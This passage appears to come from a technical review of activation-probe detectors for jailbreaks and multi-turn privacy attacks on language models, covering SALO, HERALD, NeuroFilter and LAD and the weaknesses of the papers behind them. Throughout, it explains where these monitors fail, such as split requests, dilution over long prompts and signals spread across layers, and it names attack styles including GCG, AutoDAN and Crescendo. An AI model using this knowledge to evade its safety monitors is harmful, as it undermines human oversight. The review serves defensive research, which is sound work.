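One remedy is max-pooling, which scores a prompt by its highest-scoring token. It flagged every jailbreak, but also every harmless XSTest prompt. On Llama, the highest score in an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as the average highest score within the hidden requests. A high score at the hidden request's tokens is therefore weak evidence that the probe detected the harm.

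The probe was trained only on final tokens, so its training did not penalize high scores on other tokens. Max-pooling also lets any token cause a false alarm, so the risk grows with prompt length.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several other ways to combine token scores. Suppose one prompt has the scores 1, 1, 9, 1, 1, 1 and another has 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 1.

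| Rule | One isolated peak | Three high scores together |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 9 | 5 |
| Average of all scores | 2.3 | 3 |
| Highest average of three neighbouring tokens | 3.7 | 5 |

The average is higher for the second prompt, but averaging fails on long texts. Adding 94 tokens that each score 1 lowers the second prompt's average from 3 to 1.12, while the highest average over any three consecutive tokens stays at 5.

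Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, faced this problem at Google DeepMind, where they wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes that they trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long prompts. A design called MultiMax did better. It learns several different scores and adds up the highest value of each:

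score = maxⱼ(**v**₁ · **y**ⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(**v**ₕ · **y**ⱼ)

Here **y**ⱼ is the activation at token j after some processing, and each **v** is a set of learned weights. Taking the maximum probably works because the probe learns from all of a prompt's tokens, so training can lower the scores of harmless tokens that stand out. The work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations are still only partly solved problems.

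He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that a few technical terms could similarly trigger probes for chemical and biological weapons in harmless expert discussions. Their probe averages the scores in every window of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest averages. Its training also penalises uneven scores in harmless text. They report a 35.55% improvement in the detection rate over strong existing probes at a false positive rate of 1%. However, neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so the eight windows are not independent evidence and one extreme score can raise them all.

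### Comparing two models of a sequence

Unlike these pooling rules, Doda's alternative uses the full order of the tokens. It reduces each activation to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. It then fits one hidden Markov model to the sequences from harmful training prompts and another to the sequences from harmless prompts, and checks which model gives a new sequence the higher probability.

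A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as the output of a process that is in one of several unobserved states at each step. The model specifies how likely the process is to start in each state, how likely it is to move from one state to another, and which outputs each state tends to produce. The next state depends only on the current one. Each of Doda's models has two states, and each output is the 64 numbers for one token.

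As a small example, suppose each output is either "low" or "high". In both models, the process starts in state A or B with equal probability. State A produces "low" 90% of the time, and state B produces "high" 90% of the time. In the harmful model, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.8 at each step. In the harmless model, it goes to state A with probability 0.8 from either state, so long runs of "high" are rare.

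Take the three-token sequence low, high, high. After the first token, the harmful model gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for state A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for state B. For the next token, one adds up the ways of reaching each state and multiplies by the probability that the state produces "high":

A: (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2) × 0.1 = 0.037

B: (0.45 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.117

The same calculation for the third token gives 0.0053 and 0.0909, which add up to a probability of 0.0962 for the whole sequence. The harmless model gives 0.0338. For a sequence of T tokens, the score is

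score = (log p(harmful model) − log p(harmless model)) / T

which is about 0.35 here. A positive score means that the harmful model fits better. The sequence high, low, high has the same maximum and the same average, but it scores −0.17. Dividing by T prevents a long prompt from getting an extreme score just because it has more tokens.

Doda chose the threshold using only the plain training prompts. The method caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the final-token probe had missed on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo3. It flagged 9.5%, 15.0% and 6.0% of the XSTest prompts, respectively, less than half as many as the final-token probe on each model. Doda calls the method a diagnostic, not a detector ready for use, and leaves tests with adaptive attackers and prompts of controlled length to future work.

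Prompt length could explain some of the difference in scores, because a template makes a request much longer than a typical XSTest prompt. The correlation between length and score, measured separately for jailbreaks and harmless prompts, ranged from −0.03 to 0.48. The score therefore isn't simply a measure of length, but length could still affect the difference between the two groups. Putting harmless requests into the same templates, as Zhang and colleagues did with JBShield, would have helped to test this. Doda also didn't compare the method with a version that ignores token order, so the improvement may come mostly from reading all the tokens rather than from their order.

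### Where a refusal takes shape

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced refusal across both tokens and layers in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in one word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They ran the model on the harmful question, copied its activations at one token and three neighbouring layers, and inserted them while the model processed the harmless question. If the model then refused the harmless question, the copied activations were enough to cause a refusal.

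Copying activations from the harmful word caused refusals from the early layers on. The effect was strongest in the middle layers at the token right after the word, then weakened over the following tokens and partly returned at the last one. The researchers call this pattern a refusal trajectory. In a test on Llama 3.2 3B, copying from the token after the harmful word caused a refusal in more than 60% of cases at its peak, compared with about 30% for the last token.

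Their detector, SALO, arranges the activations from about 11 middle layers in a grid of layers by tokens. Small filters move over the grid, each covering three layers and two, three or five tokens. SALO keeps each filter's highest response and combines these into one score. The researchers trained it on about 5,500 prompts, after removing known jailbreaks and anything over 400 tokens.

They compared it with a linear probe on two attacks. GCG adds a machine-optimised string to a request, while AutoDAN disguises the request in natural language. The table gives detection rates at a threshold that flags 10% of harmless XSTest prompts.

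| Model | GCG, linear probe | GCG, SALO | AutoDAN, linear probe | AutoDAN, SALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.9% | 88.3% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.0% | 96.5% | 32.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 85.4% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

The researchers write that SALO beats the linear probe on GCG by up to 75% on Mistral, but their figures show a lead of 25.5 percentage points.

SALO's advantage seems to come more from finding the few tokens with a strong signal than from following how the signal changes across tokens and layers. When the researchers replaced the filters with ones that read a single token at a single layer, detection on Llama fell only from 85.4% to 80.0% for GCG and from 100% to 98.0% for AutoDAN. Taking the average response instead of the highest one reduced AutoDAN detection to zero.

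Another comparison, with a simple baseline, raises doubts about the test itself. The baseline averages the activations over all tokens and measures the result along a refusal direction. On XSTest, this score separated harmful from harmless prompts no better than guessing, and it flagged only 26% to 32% of plain harmful requests. Yet it flagged 100% of the GCG and AutoDAN prompts on both models tested. The attack prompts must therefore differ from the harmless ones in some way other than harm, perhaps in length or format. SALO caught at least 98% of plain harmful requests, but part of its success on the attacks may come from the same difference.

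Hu, Wang and colleagues also note that SALO depends on the model recognising that a request is harmful. If the model fails to decode an encoded request, there may be no refusal trajectory to detect. They have not tested models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### Following the last token through the layers

A trace can also follow the last token from layer to layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses a harm direction **v** for each layer and records the cosine between **v** and the token's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine for harmful prompts stays near zero in roughly the first eight layers, rises steadily through the middle ones and ends at about 0.4 or more. For harmless prompts, it stays flat or fluctuates. The detector, HERALD, summarises this curve in seven numbers, including its slope and the layer where the rise begins, and gives them to a classifier with only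 288 parameters. Its reported F1 score on adversarial jailbreaks is 98.4 out of 100, compared with 96.9 for the best competing filter.

The signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts may change across layers differently for jailbreaks than for plain harmful requests. In an informal study of Llama 3.1 70B, Hoffend (2025) found that this signal kept growing through the layers for plain harmful requests, but for jailbreaks it peaked around layer 66 and then fell by 51% before the output. A detector that reads only the last layer would miss much of the signal for jailbreaks.

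### Uncertainty as the prompt unfolds

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, didn't look for harm directly. They measured how uncertain the model was about the next token at each point in the prompt. To do this in a middle layer, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to an earlier activation. This gives a probability p for each possible next token, and the uncertainty is the entropy:

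H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 if one token is certain and about 0.69 if two are equally likely. The researchers then measured whether it tends to rise or fall along the prompt. One measure, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of positions:

τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / all pairs

For the entropies 3.0, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.0, one of the six pairs rises and five fall, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67. A simpler measure, which they call monotonicity, is the share of steps between consecutive values that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is downward for Llama and Qwen, which would give this example a score of 2/3, but upward for Gemma.

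About two thirds of the way through the layers, monotonicity separated harmful requests from ordinary prompts with an average AUC of 0.94 on Llama and Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma. Kendall's τ gave AUCs of 0.75 to 0.80. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones from JailbreakBench, which are close to the harmful prompts in subject and style, the AUC for monotonicity fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma, meaning that it tended to rate the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. They conclude that monotonicity responds to how a prompt is composed rather than to whether it is harmful.

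Another result supports this conclusion. On Llama, the highest entropy at layer 0, where the model has barely processed the words, gave an AUC of 0.93 with the ordinary prompts. Simple differences in wording may therefore account for much of the separation. The study is about jailbreaks, but its harmful prompts were mostly plain requests from standard collections. It also did not compare the method with simple measures such as prompt length or topic.

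### Patterns shared by many prompts

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, look for patterns that recur across prompts, token positions and activation entries. For each layer, they stack the activations of all the prompts into a three-dimensional array. They then approximate each number x in the array, for prompt i, position j and entry k, as a sum of 20 products:

xᵢⱼₖ ≈ aᵢ₁bⱼ₁cₖ₁ + … + aᵢ₂₀bⱼ₂₀cₖ₂₀

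Each product represents one pattern. The values of b give the positions where the pattern occurs, the values of c give the activation entries it involves, and the values of a give how strongly each prompt shows it. A small classifier then takes a prompt's 20 values of a as input. Across eight models, this method separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well, often from the early layers on. Because each pattern is tied to fixed positions, the same request does not produce the same pattern at token 30 in one prompt and token 300 in another.

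The researchers also used the classifiers to interfere with jailbreaks. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its trained refusals and skipped any layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved 94 of 100 harmless answers. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 and preserved 92. They counted incoherent text as a successful defence and don't report how many jailbreaks would have worked without the intervention.

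Most of the 22 remaining jailbreaks used role-play and repeated their instructions throughout the prompt. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that some attacks got through because their influence was spread over many layers and no single layer reached the threshold. Adding up the evidence across layers might catch these. Most of the prompts in the study gave the model a persona or told it to ignore its rules, and none came from an automated attack such as GCG.

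### Whole requests and scattered parts

The jailbreaks tested by Doda and by Hu, Wang and colleagues disguise a request that is harmful in itself. The attacker states the request in a few tokens, and a detector can succeed by finding them. If the attacker instead asks for a bank's tone of voice, an urgent message and a link, they never state the phishing request in any group of tokens.

Which tokens a detector should read depends on how the request is hidden. For a disguised request, Doda's results favour reading the tokens before the end. When the request is split into scattered parts, no activation can represent the combined request until the model has read the last part it needs, because a token receives information only from earlier ones. The last few tokens of the prompt may therefore be the only place where the combination could appear before the model answers. It may be missing even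 there, as in the hidden-word jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues traced, where the model put the word together only as it wrote.

The restriction on attention also limits the main theoretical argument for SALO. Text added after a harmful request can't change the activations at the request's own tokens, so a GCG string at the end of a prompt can't erase the trace. But earlier text can change those activations, and in a multi-step jailbreak the innocent-looking material comes first. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that such material can make a probe classify a harmful answer as harmless.

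Traces across layers are in principle better suited to this problem, because a model can combine ideas at a single token across successive layers, as Claude did with Dallas, Texas and Austin. A rise in HERALD's harm score in the later layers could mark where the model combines the parts into something harmful. But a plain harmful request produces the same kind of rise, so this alone doesn't show that the model has inferred anything.

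Researchers could use the four-fragment prompts of Fu and colleagues to test directly whether a detector responds to inferred harm. For each prompt, they could write a second one of equal length, changing a single fragment so that the combined result is harmless. A detector that responds to the inferred harm should flag only the original, while one that responds to the subject, length or puzzle-like format would flag both.

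## Movement between turns along a learned direction

Within a single prompt, a detector can compare activations across tokens or layers. In a conversation, it can also compare the activation after each message with the activation after the previous one. Das and Fioretto built a detector called NeuroFilter on this comparison. They published the paper in January 2026 and have since revised it.

NeuroFilter is meant to stop AI agents from disclosing personal information, and only one of its multi-turn tests deals with harms such as crime or hate speech. In its main setting, whether a disclosure is harmful depends on who receives the information. A doctor may need a patient's family history, but an insurance representative could use it to refuse cover. Das and Fioretto express this with a function ψ, which is 1 if a person in a given role is allowed to have a given piece of information and 0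 if not. A conversation counts as an attack if the user seeks any information for which ψ is 0, even if the agent never reveals it.

### Velocity and the cumulative score

Let **a**ₜ be the activation at the end of the user's t-th message, when the model has the earlier conversation in front of it. The activation velocity is the change since the previous turn:

**v**ₜ = **a**ₜ − **a**ₜ₋₁

Das and Fioretto train a linear probe on velocities from attacks and from harmless conversations. Its weights **w** form a direction in which attacks tend to move the activation. The detector's score after t turns, which they call the cumulative activation drift, adds up how far each step went in that direction:

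Cₜ = **w** · **v**₁ + **w** · **v**₂ + … + **w** · **v**ₜ

Adding up the movement across turns is meant to catch attackers whose individual steps are too small to stand out. Suppose an insurance representative asks about a patient's last hospital visit, then the medicines prescribed there, then how long the patient has taken them, and finally whether a parent had the same illness. If the four steps contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the running total is 0.2, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.0. A detector with a threshold of 1.5 flags the conversation at the fourth message, although no single step reaches 1.5.

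### Only the end points count

The sum is simpler than it looks. Written out for three turns, it is

C₃ = **w** · (**a**₁ − **a**₀) + **w** · (**a**₂ − **a**₁) + **w** · (**a**₃ − **a**₂)

where **a**₀ is the activation before the user's first message. Both **a**₁ and **a**₂ occur once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The same happens for any number of turns, which leaves

Cₜ = **w** · (**a**ₜ − **a**₀)

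For example, take **w** = (1, 0.5) and the activations (1, 1), (3, 0), (2, 4) and (5, 3). The dot products of **w** with the three steps between them are 1.5, 1 and 2.5, which add up to 5. Subtracting the first activation from the last gives (4, 2), whose dot product with **w** is also 5.

Das and Fioretto acknowledge in an appendix that the score measures displacement from the starting activation. Elsewhere they describe it as capturing gradual steering, but a user who reaches a given state in ten small steps gets the same score as one who reaches it in a single jump. The score can also fall if the user approaches a forbidden subject and then returns to a permitted one, so the monitor has to check it at every turn. Adding up the sizes of the steps, whatever their direction, would record such detours.

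The cancellation also helps when an odd phrase pushes the activation along **w** in one turn and the next turn brings it back, because the phrase then has no lasting effect on the score. In GAVEL's presence vector, by contrast, a concept that the classifier detects by mistake stays until the window has passed.

Unlike an ordinary probe on the current activation, NeuroFilter subtracts the starting state, which removes whatever the agent's instructions and the patient's file contributed before the user wrote anything. This can help when the files differ between conversations. But if every conversation starts from the same state, **w** · **a**₀ is a constant, and subtracting it only moves the threshold.

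The other difference is that the probe learns its direction from changes between turns, but the gain from this may also be small. The average velocity over a 20-turn conversation is (**a**₂₀ − **a**₀)/20, because the states in between cancel again. Subtracting the average velocity of harmless conversations from that of attacks would therefore give the same direction as using the total displacements. A trained probe can find a different direction because it also accounts for how much the examples vary, and single steps may vary differently from whole conversations.

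Das and Fioretto tested this by training a second probe on the displacement from the start of the conversation at each turn. On new conversations similar to the training ones, NeuroFilter raised one false alarm and the displacement probe made no errors. Against an attacker with a different style, NeuroFilter caught every attack and the displacement probe missed two. Das and Fioretto suspect that the displacement probe learned something specific to the training attacks, but they call the result preliminary. The two probes made only three errors in total, which is too few to show that velocities work better than displacements.

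The probe's constant b needs more care here than in a filter for single prompts, because adding up full probe scores would give Cₜ + t × b, and the probe's dividing line would move by b with every turn. Das and Fioretto leave the constant out and compare Cₜ with one threshold. They choose this threshold by repeatedly holding back part of the training data, or set it to zero in some experiments.

The calculation needs very little compute or memory. Das and Fioretto count 10,240 arithmetic operations per turn for Qwen 2.5 32B, one multiplication and one addition for each of the activation's 5,120 entries. This adds the 0.06 milliseconds of delay mentioned earlier and takes 40 KiB of memory, enough for two vectors of that length. An earlier version of the paper gave 3.22 nanoseconds and 10 KiB, so the delay depends heavily on what one includes, but it is negligible either way. Because of the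 cancellation, the operator needs to store only the weights and the single number **w** · **a**₀, not the previous activation.

### Conversations about insurance and scheduling

The main tests use attacks from an automated adversary that *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) introduced for auditing AI agents, and which adapts its questions as the conversation develops. In that study, the adversary succeeded up to 75% of the time when the rules prohibited a disclosure only in certain contexts. The audited agent often revealed fragments that looked harmless but together gave the sensitive fact.

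Das and Fioretto used this adversary to generate 80 attacks and 80 harmless conversations of 20 turns each, and set aside half of them for testing. (The rival firewall's miss rate of 2.5% is consistent with this reading of their numbers, since it equals one miss in 40 test attacks.) Besides the insurance scenario, they tested one in which the agent arranges an interview. The agent may tell the interviewer when its user is free, but may not reveal anything about when the user is busy.

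In the insurance scenario, NeuroFilter missed none of the 40 attacks on Qwen 2.5 32B. Llama Guard missed 65% of them according to the current version of the paper, and all of them according to an earlier version. NeuroFilter's result is good, but 40 attacks are too few to establish that its miss rate is close to zero, because a detector that misses 7% of attacks would still catch all 40 about one time in 18.

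The researchers also measured how soon the detector could distinguish attacks from harmless conversations on Qwen, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.3 70B. The average score rose for attacks and fell for harmless conversations. In the insurance scenario, the detector first classified all test conversations correctly after at most four turns on every model, and the earliest leak came after four turns. The filter reads each message before the agent answers it, so a flag at the fourth message can still prevent a leak in the fourth reply, but a flag one message later would miss the earliest leak. The interview scenario left more time, since the detector classified all conversations correctly after at most six turns and the earliest leak came after 15.

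If the filter acts at every turn, it can interrupt harmless conversations despite its perfect accuracy at turn four. Das and Fioretto infer from that accuracy that the filter leaves these conversations alone. But a harmless conversation that crosses the threshold at turn three and drops below it at turn four counts as correct, even though the agent has already refused to answer. The single false alarm in the comparison with the displacement probe occurred at turn three. The operator could set the filter to wait until turn four, but an attacker faster than those in the test would then get an answer before the filter acts.

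Earlier work on activation probes mostly dealt with single prompts, and Das and Fioretto report that probes trained on single prompts failed on these conversations. This is a reason to train on conversations, but not specifically on velocities, because an ordinary probe could also learn from activations late in a conversation.

### What a false positive rate of 0.05% can mean

Das and Fioretto report a multi-turn false positive rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, for NeuroFilter in their main results table. The test set is too small for such a figure. With 40 harmless conversations, a single false alarm is 2.5%. Even if one counts each of their 800 turns separately, a single false alarm is 0.125%.

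The number is most likely a fraction in a column of percentages, which would make it 5%, or two of the 40 conversations. Another number in the same column has this problem. Das and Fioretto report a false positive rate of 0.0054% for a detector based on a sparse autoencoder, which they tested on single prompts. That test had about 2,400 harmless cases, so even one false alarm would give a rate of about 0.04%. As a fraction, 0.0054 corresponds to 13 false alarms, which is possible.

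The 0.05 also appears in an earlier version of the paper, which used half as many conversations. One false alarm among 20 harmless conversations would produce this number, and the researchers may not have updated it. In the text, they write that NeuroFilter preserves all of the agent's usefulness, which suggests no false alarms. The evidence therefore fits anything from zero to two false alarms in 40 conversations. If there were two, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 17%. This test is not enough evidence to plan around a rate of one false alarm in 2,000 conversations.

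### A sparse autoencoder trained on children's stories

The autoencoder was also a weak baseline because Das and Fioretto trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written in a small child's vocabulary. An autoencoder trained on such stories is unlikely to learn separate features for diagnoses, insurance claims or who may know what. The comparison therefore can't show how NeuroFilter would perform against an autoencoder trained on broad text. It also covers only single prompts, so it doesn't test activation velocity.

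Despite this handicap, the autoencoder's best layer classified 99.58% of the test cases correctly. The test must have been easy. Its 16,000 cases come from only 80 prompts, each combined with 200 patient files. No combination of prompt and file was in both the training and the test data, but the same prompt could be in both with different files, so a detector could do well by recognising prompts from its training data. The same caution applies to NeuroFilter's perfect score on this test.

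Training the autoencoder took about four million times as much computation as training the linear probe. An operator who wants to detect one well-defined kind of misuse and has labelled examples of it can avoid nearly all of that computation by choosing the probe.

### Split requests on many subjects

The hardest test for NeuroFilter used split requests. *FRACTURED-SORRY-Bench* (Priyanshu and Vijay, 2024) breaks harmful requests from an existing collection, SORRY-Bench, into sub-questions that look innocuous. This raised the success rate of attacks on four OpenAI models by up to 46.22% compared with baseline methods. SORRY-Bench covers many kinds of harm. It contains 450 items, according to the *SORRY-Bench* page from AIMS, a laboratory at Stanford.

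Das and Fioretto first used 100 of these attacks and 100 harmless conversations, setting aside 30% for testing. On each of the three models, accuracy was above 80% after three turns and peaked above 85%. They later enlarged the set to 450 conversations of each kind, with one attack for every item in the original collection, and used 40% for testing.

With 60 test conversations, an accuracy of 85% means that 51 were classified correctly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 92%. Accuracy also combines missed attacks and false alarms. If the two error rates were equal, the detector would miss 15% of attacks and flag 15% of harmless conversations. That false alarm rate is far too high for a filter that stops every conversation it flags.

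More training conversations of the same kind would probably not improve accuracy much. On the larger set, probes for GPT-OSS 20B trained on 150 conversations were within two percentage points of the accuracy of those trained on 250 at all but two of the turns. Probes trained on 100 were mostly within six points.

Das and Fioretto blame the variety of the attacks. In the insurance scenario, every attacker wants something from the same patient's records, so one direction may cover them all. The split requests aim at hate speech, explicit content, criminal advice and unqualified medical or legal advice, among other things, and these may have little in common in the model's activations. Das and Fioretto propose training a separate probe for each kind of harm. This could raise the detection rate, but each additional probe adds another chance of a false alarm.

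Despite the errors, this result is more relevant to multi-step jailbreaks than the perfect scores on insurance. The attacker in a split request never asks the model for the combined answer, and the probe still distinguished most of the attacks from harmless conversations. However, when a request about a weapon is split into several questions, they are often still about weapons, so the probe may have detected the subject rather than where the questions were leading. Ruling this out would require harmless conversations about the same subjects. Das and Fioretto also didn't train a text classifier on these conversations, so it is unclear whether activations were needed.

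### New attackers and new settings

A probe trained on one automated adversary might learn only that adversary's habits. To check this, Das and Fioretto had GPT-4o mini attack the insurance agent with Crescendo, the escalating attack from the Microsoft experiments, while NeuroFilter was running. NeuroFilter flagged all of these attacks, although it was trained only on the other adversary, so its direction isn't tied to one style of questioning. But the Crescendo attackers sought the same kind of information from the same kind of agent as in training, and the test included no harmless users with an unfamiliar style, who might have caused false alarms.

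The direction depends on the setting. With probes for single prompts on Qwen 2.5 32B, the direction for prohibited insurance questions was almost at right angles to the one for prohibited scheduling questions in every layer. Moving along one direction therefore has almost no effect on the score for the other, so a filter built for one setting would be nearly useless in the other.

Another of their experiments suggests why. They trained a separate probe for each prohibited subject, such as one part of the medical record, to recognise only whether a prompt asked about that subject. The training included no examples of permitted and prohibited disclosures. A weighted combination of these probes still identified prohibited requests with more than 90% accuracy in most of the later layers. Much of what Das and Fioretto call privacy-violating intent may therefore be the subject of the question.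 For the insurance agent, the subject is often enough to identify a prohibited request, because the rules list which subjects are off limits. The subject would not be enough if two people in the same role could ask about it for different reasons.

The probe also learns only the rules reflected in its training examples. If the hospital later allows insurers to see a patient's past treatments, a GAVEL operator could edit a formula, but NeuroFilter would need new labels and a new direction. Das and Fioretto therefore leave whoever deploys the agent to define all the disclosure rules in advance.

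## Distance travelled over a whole conversation

NeuroFilter's velocity score depends only on where an activation starts and ends, because the steps in between cancel. Latent Adversarial Detection (LAD), which Kulkarni published in April 2026, measures those steps. It is based on the idea that an attacker's changes of approach make the activation travel further than in an ordinary conversation. Kulkarni calls this "adversarial restlessness" and finds a consistent signal only in the size of the movement, not its direction.

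This doesn't necessarily contradict Das and Fioretto, who found a useful direction. Their insurance attackers all wanted something from the same kind of patient record. Kulkarni's attackers had many different aims, in subjects from cloud computing to logistics, so their attacks may have no direction in common.

### Five measures of movement

LAD reads the activation at the last token of each user message, with the whole earlier conversation in front of the model. Let **a**ₜ be the activation at the user's t-th message. LAD computes five numbers from the sequence:

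| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | dₜ = \|**a**ₜ − **a**ₜ₋₁\| | Distance moved since the previous user message |
| Cosine similarity | cos(**a**ₜ, **a**ₜ₋₁) | How closely the last two activations point the same way |
| Path length | Cₜ = d₂ + d₃ + … + dₜ | Total distance moved so far |
| Acceleration | dₜ − dₜ₋₁ | Change in step size |
| Mean step | Cₜ / (t − 1) | Average distance per step |

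The first message has no earlier message to compare with, so its cosine is set to 1 and the other measures to 0. The step size is the length of the activation velocity that Das and Fioretto use.

For example, suppose activations have two entries and the harm direction is (1, 0), so only changes in the first entry count as movement toward harm. Over four messages, conversation A moves through (0, 0), (3, 4), (0, 8) and (3, 12), and conversation B moves through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). Both shift by 3 along the harm direction, so NeuroFilter would give them the same score. But A has a path length of 15, because each of its three steps has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, while B takes three steps of length 1 and has a path length of 3.

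A harmless conversation can match A. Suppose a user asks for a recipe, then help with a tax form, then a summary of a football match and finally ideas for a birthday present. If this conversation, C, moves through (0, 0), (−3, 4), (0, 8) and (−3, 12), it is the mirror image of A. After the fourth message, the measures are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift along the harm direction | 3 | 3 | −3 |
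| Step size | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Path length | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean step | 5 | 1 | 5 |

All five of LAD's measures are the same for A and C, although C has moved away from harm. The phishing conversation could also have a shorter path than C, since the four phishing requests are all about writing to a bank's customers.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a change of subject affects the distance travelled. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that a model's earlier hidden states had less influence on its later ones when the subject of a simulated conversation was inconsistent. Weaker influence would allow larger jumps between turns, though the result concerns influence rather than distance.

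None of the five measures records whether the path bends, even though changes of direction are part of Kulkarni's explanation. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), a study of reasoning over several turns, measures bending with the cosine between consecutive steps, which is near 1 when the activation keeps moving in the same direction and near −1 when it turns back. The cosine is 1 throughout B and 7/25 = 0.28 at both bends in A. C bends in the same way as A, so the cosine wouldn't separate those two, but it could separate A from a conversation with equally long steps in a straight line.

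### Joining the measures to the activation

Distance alone can't separate A from C, so LAD also gives its classifier the current activation. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the input is the activation's 5,120 entries plus the five measures.

The classifier uses boosted decision trees, in an implementation called XGBoost. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether the path length is above 10, and the answers lead to a number. The first tree makes a rough prediction, and each later tree learns to correct the errors that remain. The classifier adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the sum into a probability:

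probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

If one tree contributes 0.8 because the path is long and another contributes 0.6 because of an entry in the activation, the sum is 1.4 and the probability is about 0.80. Kulkarni uses 300 trees, each with up to six tests in a row. This allows a tree to raise the probability for a long path only when the activation also has certain values, whereas a linear probe gives path length the same weight in every conversation. LAD flags a conversation as soon as the probability at any user message exceeds 0.5.

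A second version first uses a small network to compress the activation to 128 numbers. The network is trained to place activations with the same label close together and those with different labels far apart, which is meant to remove differences in style. The trees then take these 128 numbers and the five measures as input.

### Conversations and labels

Kulkarni used three sources. One is a set of 1,922 synthetic conversations, 1,125 for training and 797 for testing, in which a large model, Qwen3-235B, wrote both sides. The attacks include gradual escalation, trust building, false background information, misuse of tools and instructions split into fragments. The harmless conversations often cover the same subjects, such as a consultant's advice on securing a home network.

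Each synthetic turn has one of three labels: benign, pivoting (steering toward the harmful aim without stating it) or adversarial (an openly harmful request or help with one). In one attack, the user asks about late deliveries, then about avoiding customs checks, and then about falsifying shipping documents. The questions about customs are pivoting turns, since a manager with delayed goods might ask them too.

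The second source is *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of a million real conversations that people had with 25 models on a free website. Kulkarni took 2,000 of these and labelled each message by whether OpenAI's moderation service had flagged it. The third source, SafeDialBench, contributes 500 conversations, all attacks.

Kulkarni obtained activations by running these stored conversations, generated wholly or partly by another model, through the monitored models. The results therefore show whether LAD detects such conversations, not whether the attacks would have worked on the monitored models.

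### Gains on synthetic conversations

The classifier detected 76.2% of the attacks in new synthetic conversations when given only the current activation. Adding the five measures raised this to 93.8%. Both versions used the same activation, so the measures must add something the classifier hadn't learned to extract from it alone. The choice of layer changed accuracy by less than 1.2 percentage points.

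The signal also appeared in four model families. The table shows the results after training on all three sources.

| Monitored model | Synthetic attacks flagged | Harmless synthetic conversations flagged | Real attacks flagged | Harmless real conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.2% | 0.5% | 58.3% | 6.9% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 93.9% | 1.0% | 56.1% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 2.0% | 55.3% | 5.4% |
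| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.3% | 1.5% | 52.3% | 4.9% |

The signal is unlikely to be an accident of one model's activations, because the results were similar on four models. But all four were tested on the same conversations, so the signal could still come from a peculiarity of that data.

Path length is much less useful without the classifier. A simple threshold on it caught 99–100% of the attacks in the combined test set but also flagged 29–62% of the harmless conversations. Many harmless conversations travel as far as some attacks, although attacks may travel further on average.

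### Flags before the harmful request

An early flag would let an operator intervene before the model receives an openly harmful request. In the main synthetic test, LAD flagged 22–26% of attacks before the first adversarial turn, depending on the model. On average, the flag came only 0.1 to 0.3 turns before that turn.

The attacks in this test average 1.9 pivoting turns. Kulkarni therefore generated 329 more conversations with an average of 6.7, and early detection rose to 66–83%, with an average lead of 1.3 to 1.6 turns. Slower attacks give LAD more time, but the extra turns also lengthen the path and give the detector more chances to raise a flag, so part of the improvement could come from length rather than better recognition of steering.

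Early detection also depends on the type of attack. On Llama 3.1 70B, LAD flagged 44% of gradual escalations early, but only 16% of attacks that split the instructions into fragments. It eventually caught 96% of the fragmented attacks in the synthetic data, but usually too late to act before an openly harmful turn. For tool misuse, the average flag came after the first adversarial turn. Kulkarni says this is because individual tool requests resemble ordinary use.

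### Failure on real conversations

When Kulkarni trained LAD only on synthetic conversations, it flagged nearly every harmless real conversation. The false positive rate was 99.1% in one test and about 97% or more in all of them. An operator who had seen only the synthetic results would have had no warning of this.

Adding real conversations to the training data brought the false positive rate down to a few percent. In one experiment, it fell from 99% to below 1% when a quarter of the training data was real. But after mixed training, the detectors caught only 47–71% of real attacks, and 52–58% in the results by model above. All four versions missed the same 32 attacks.

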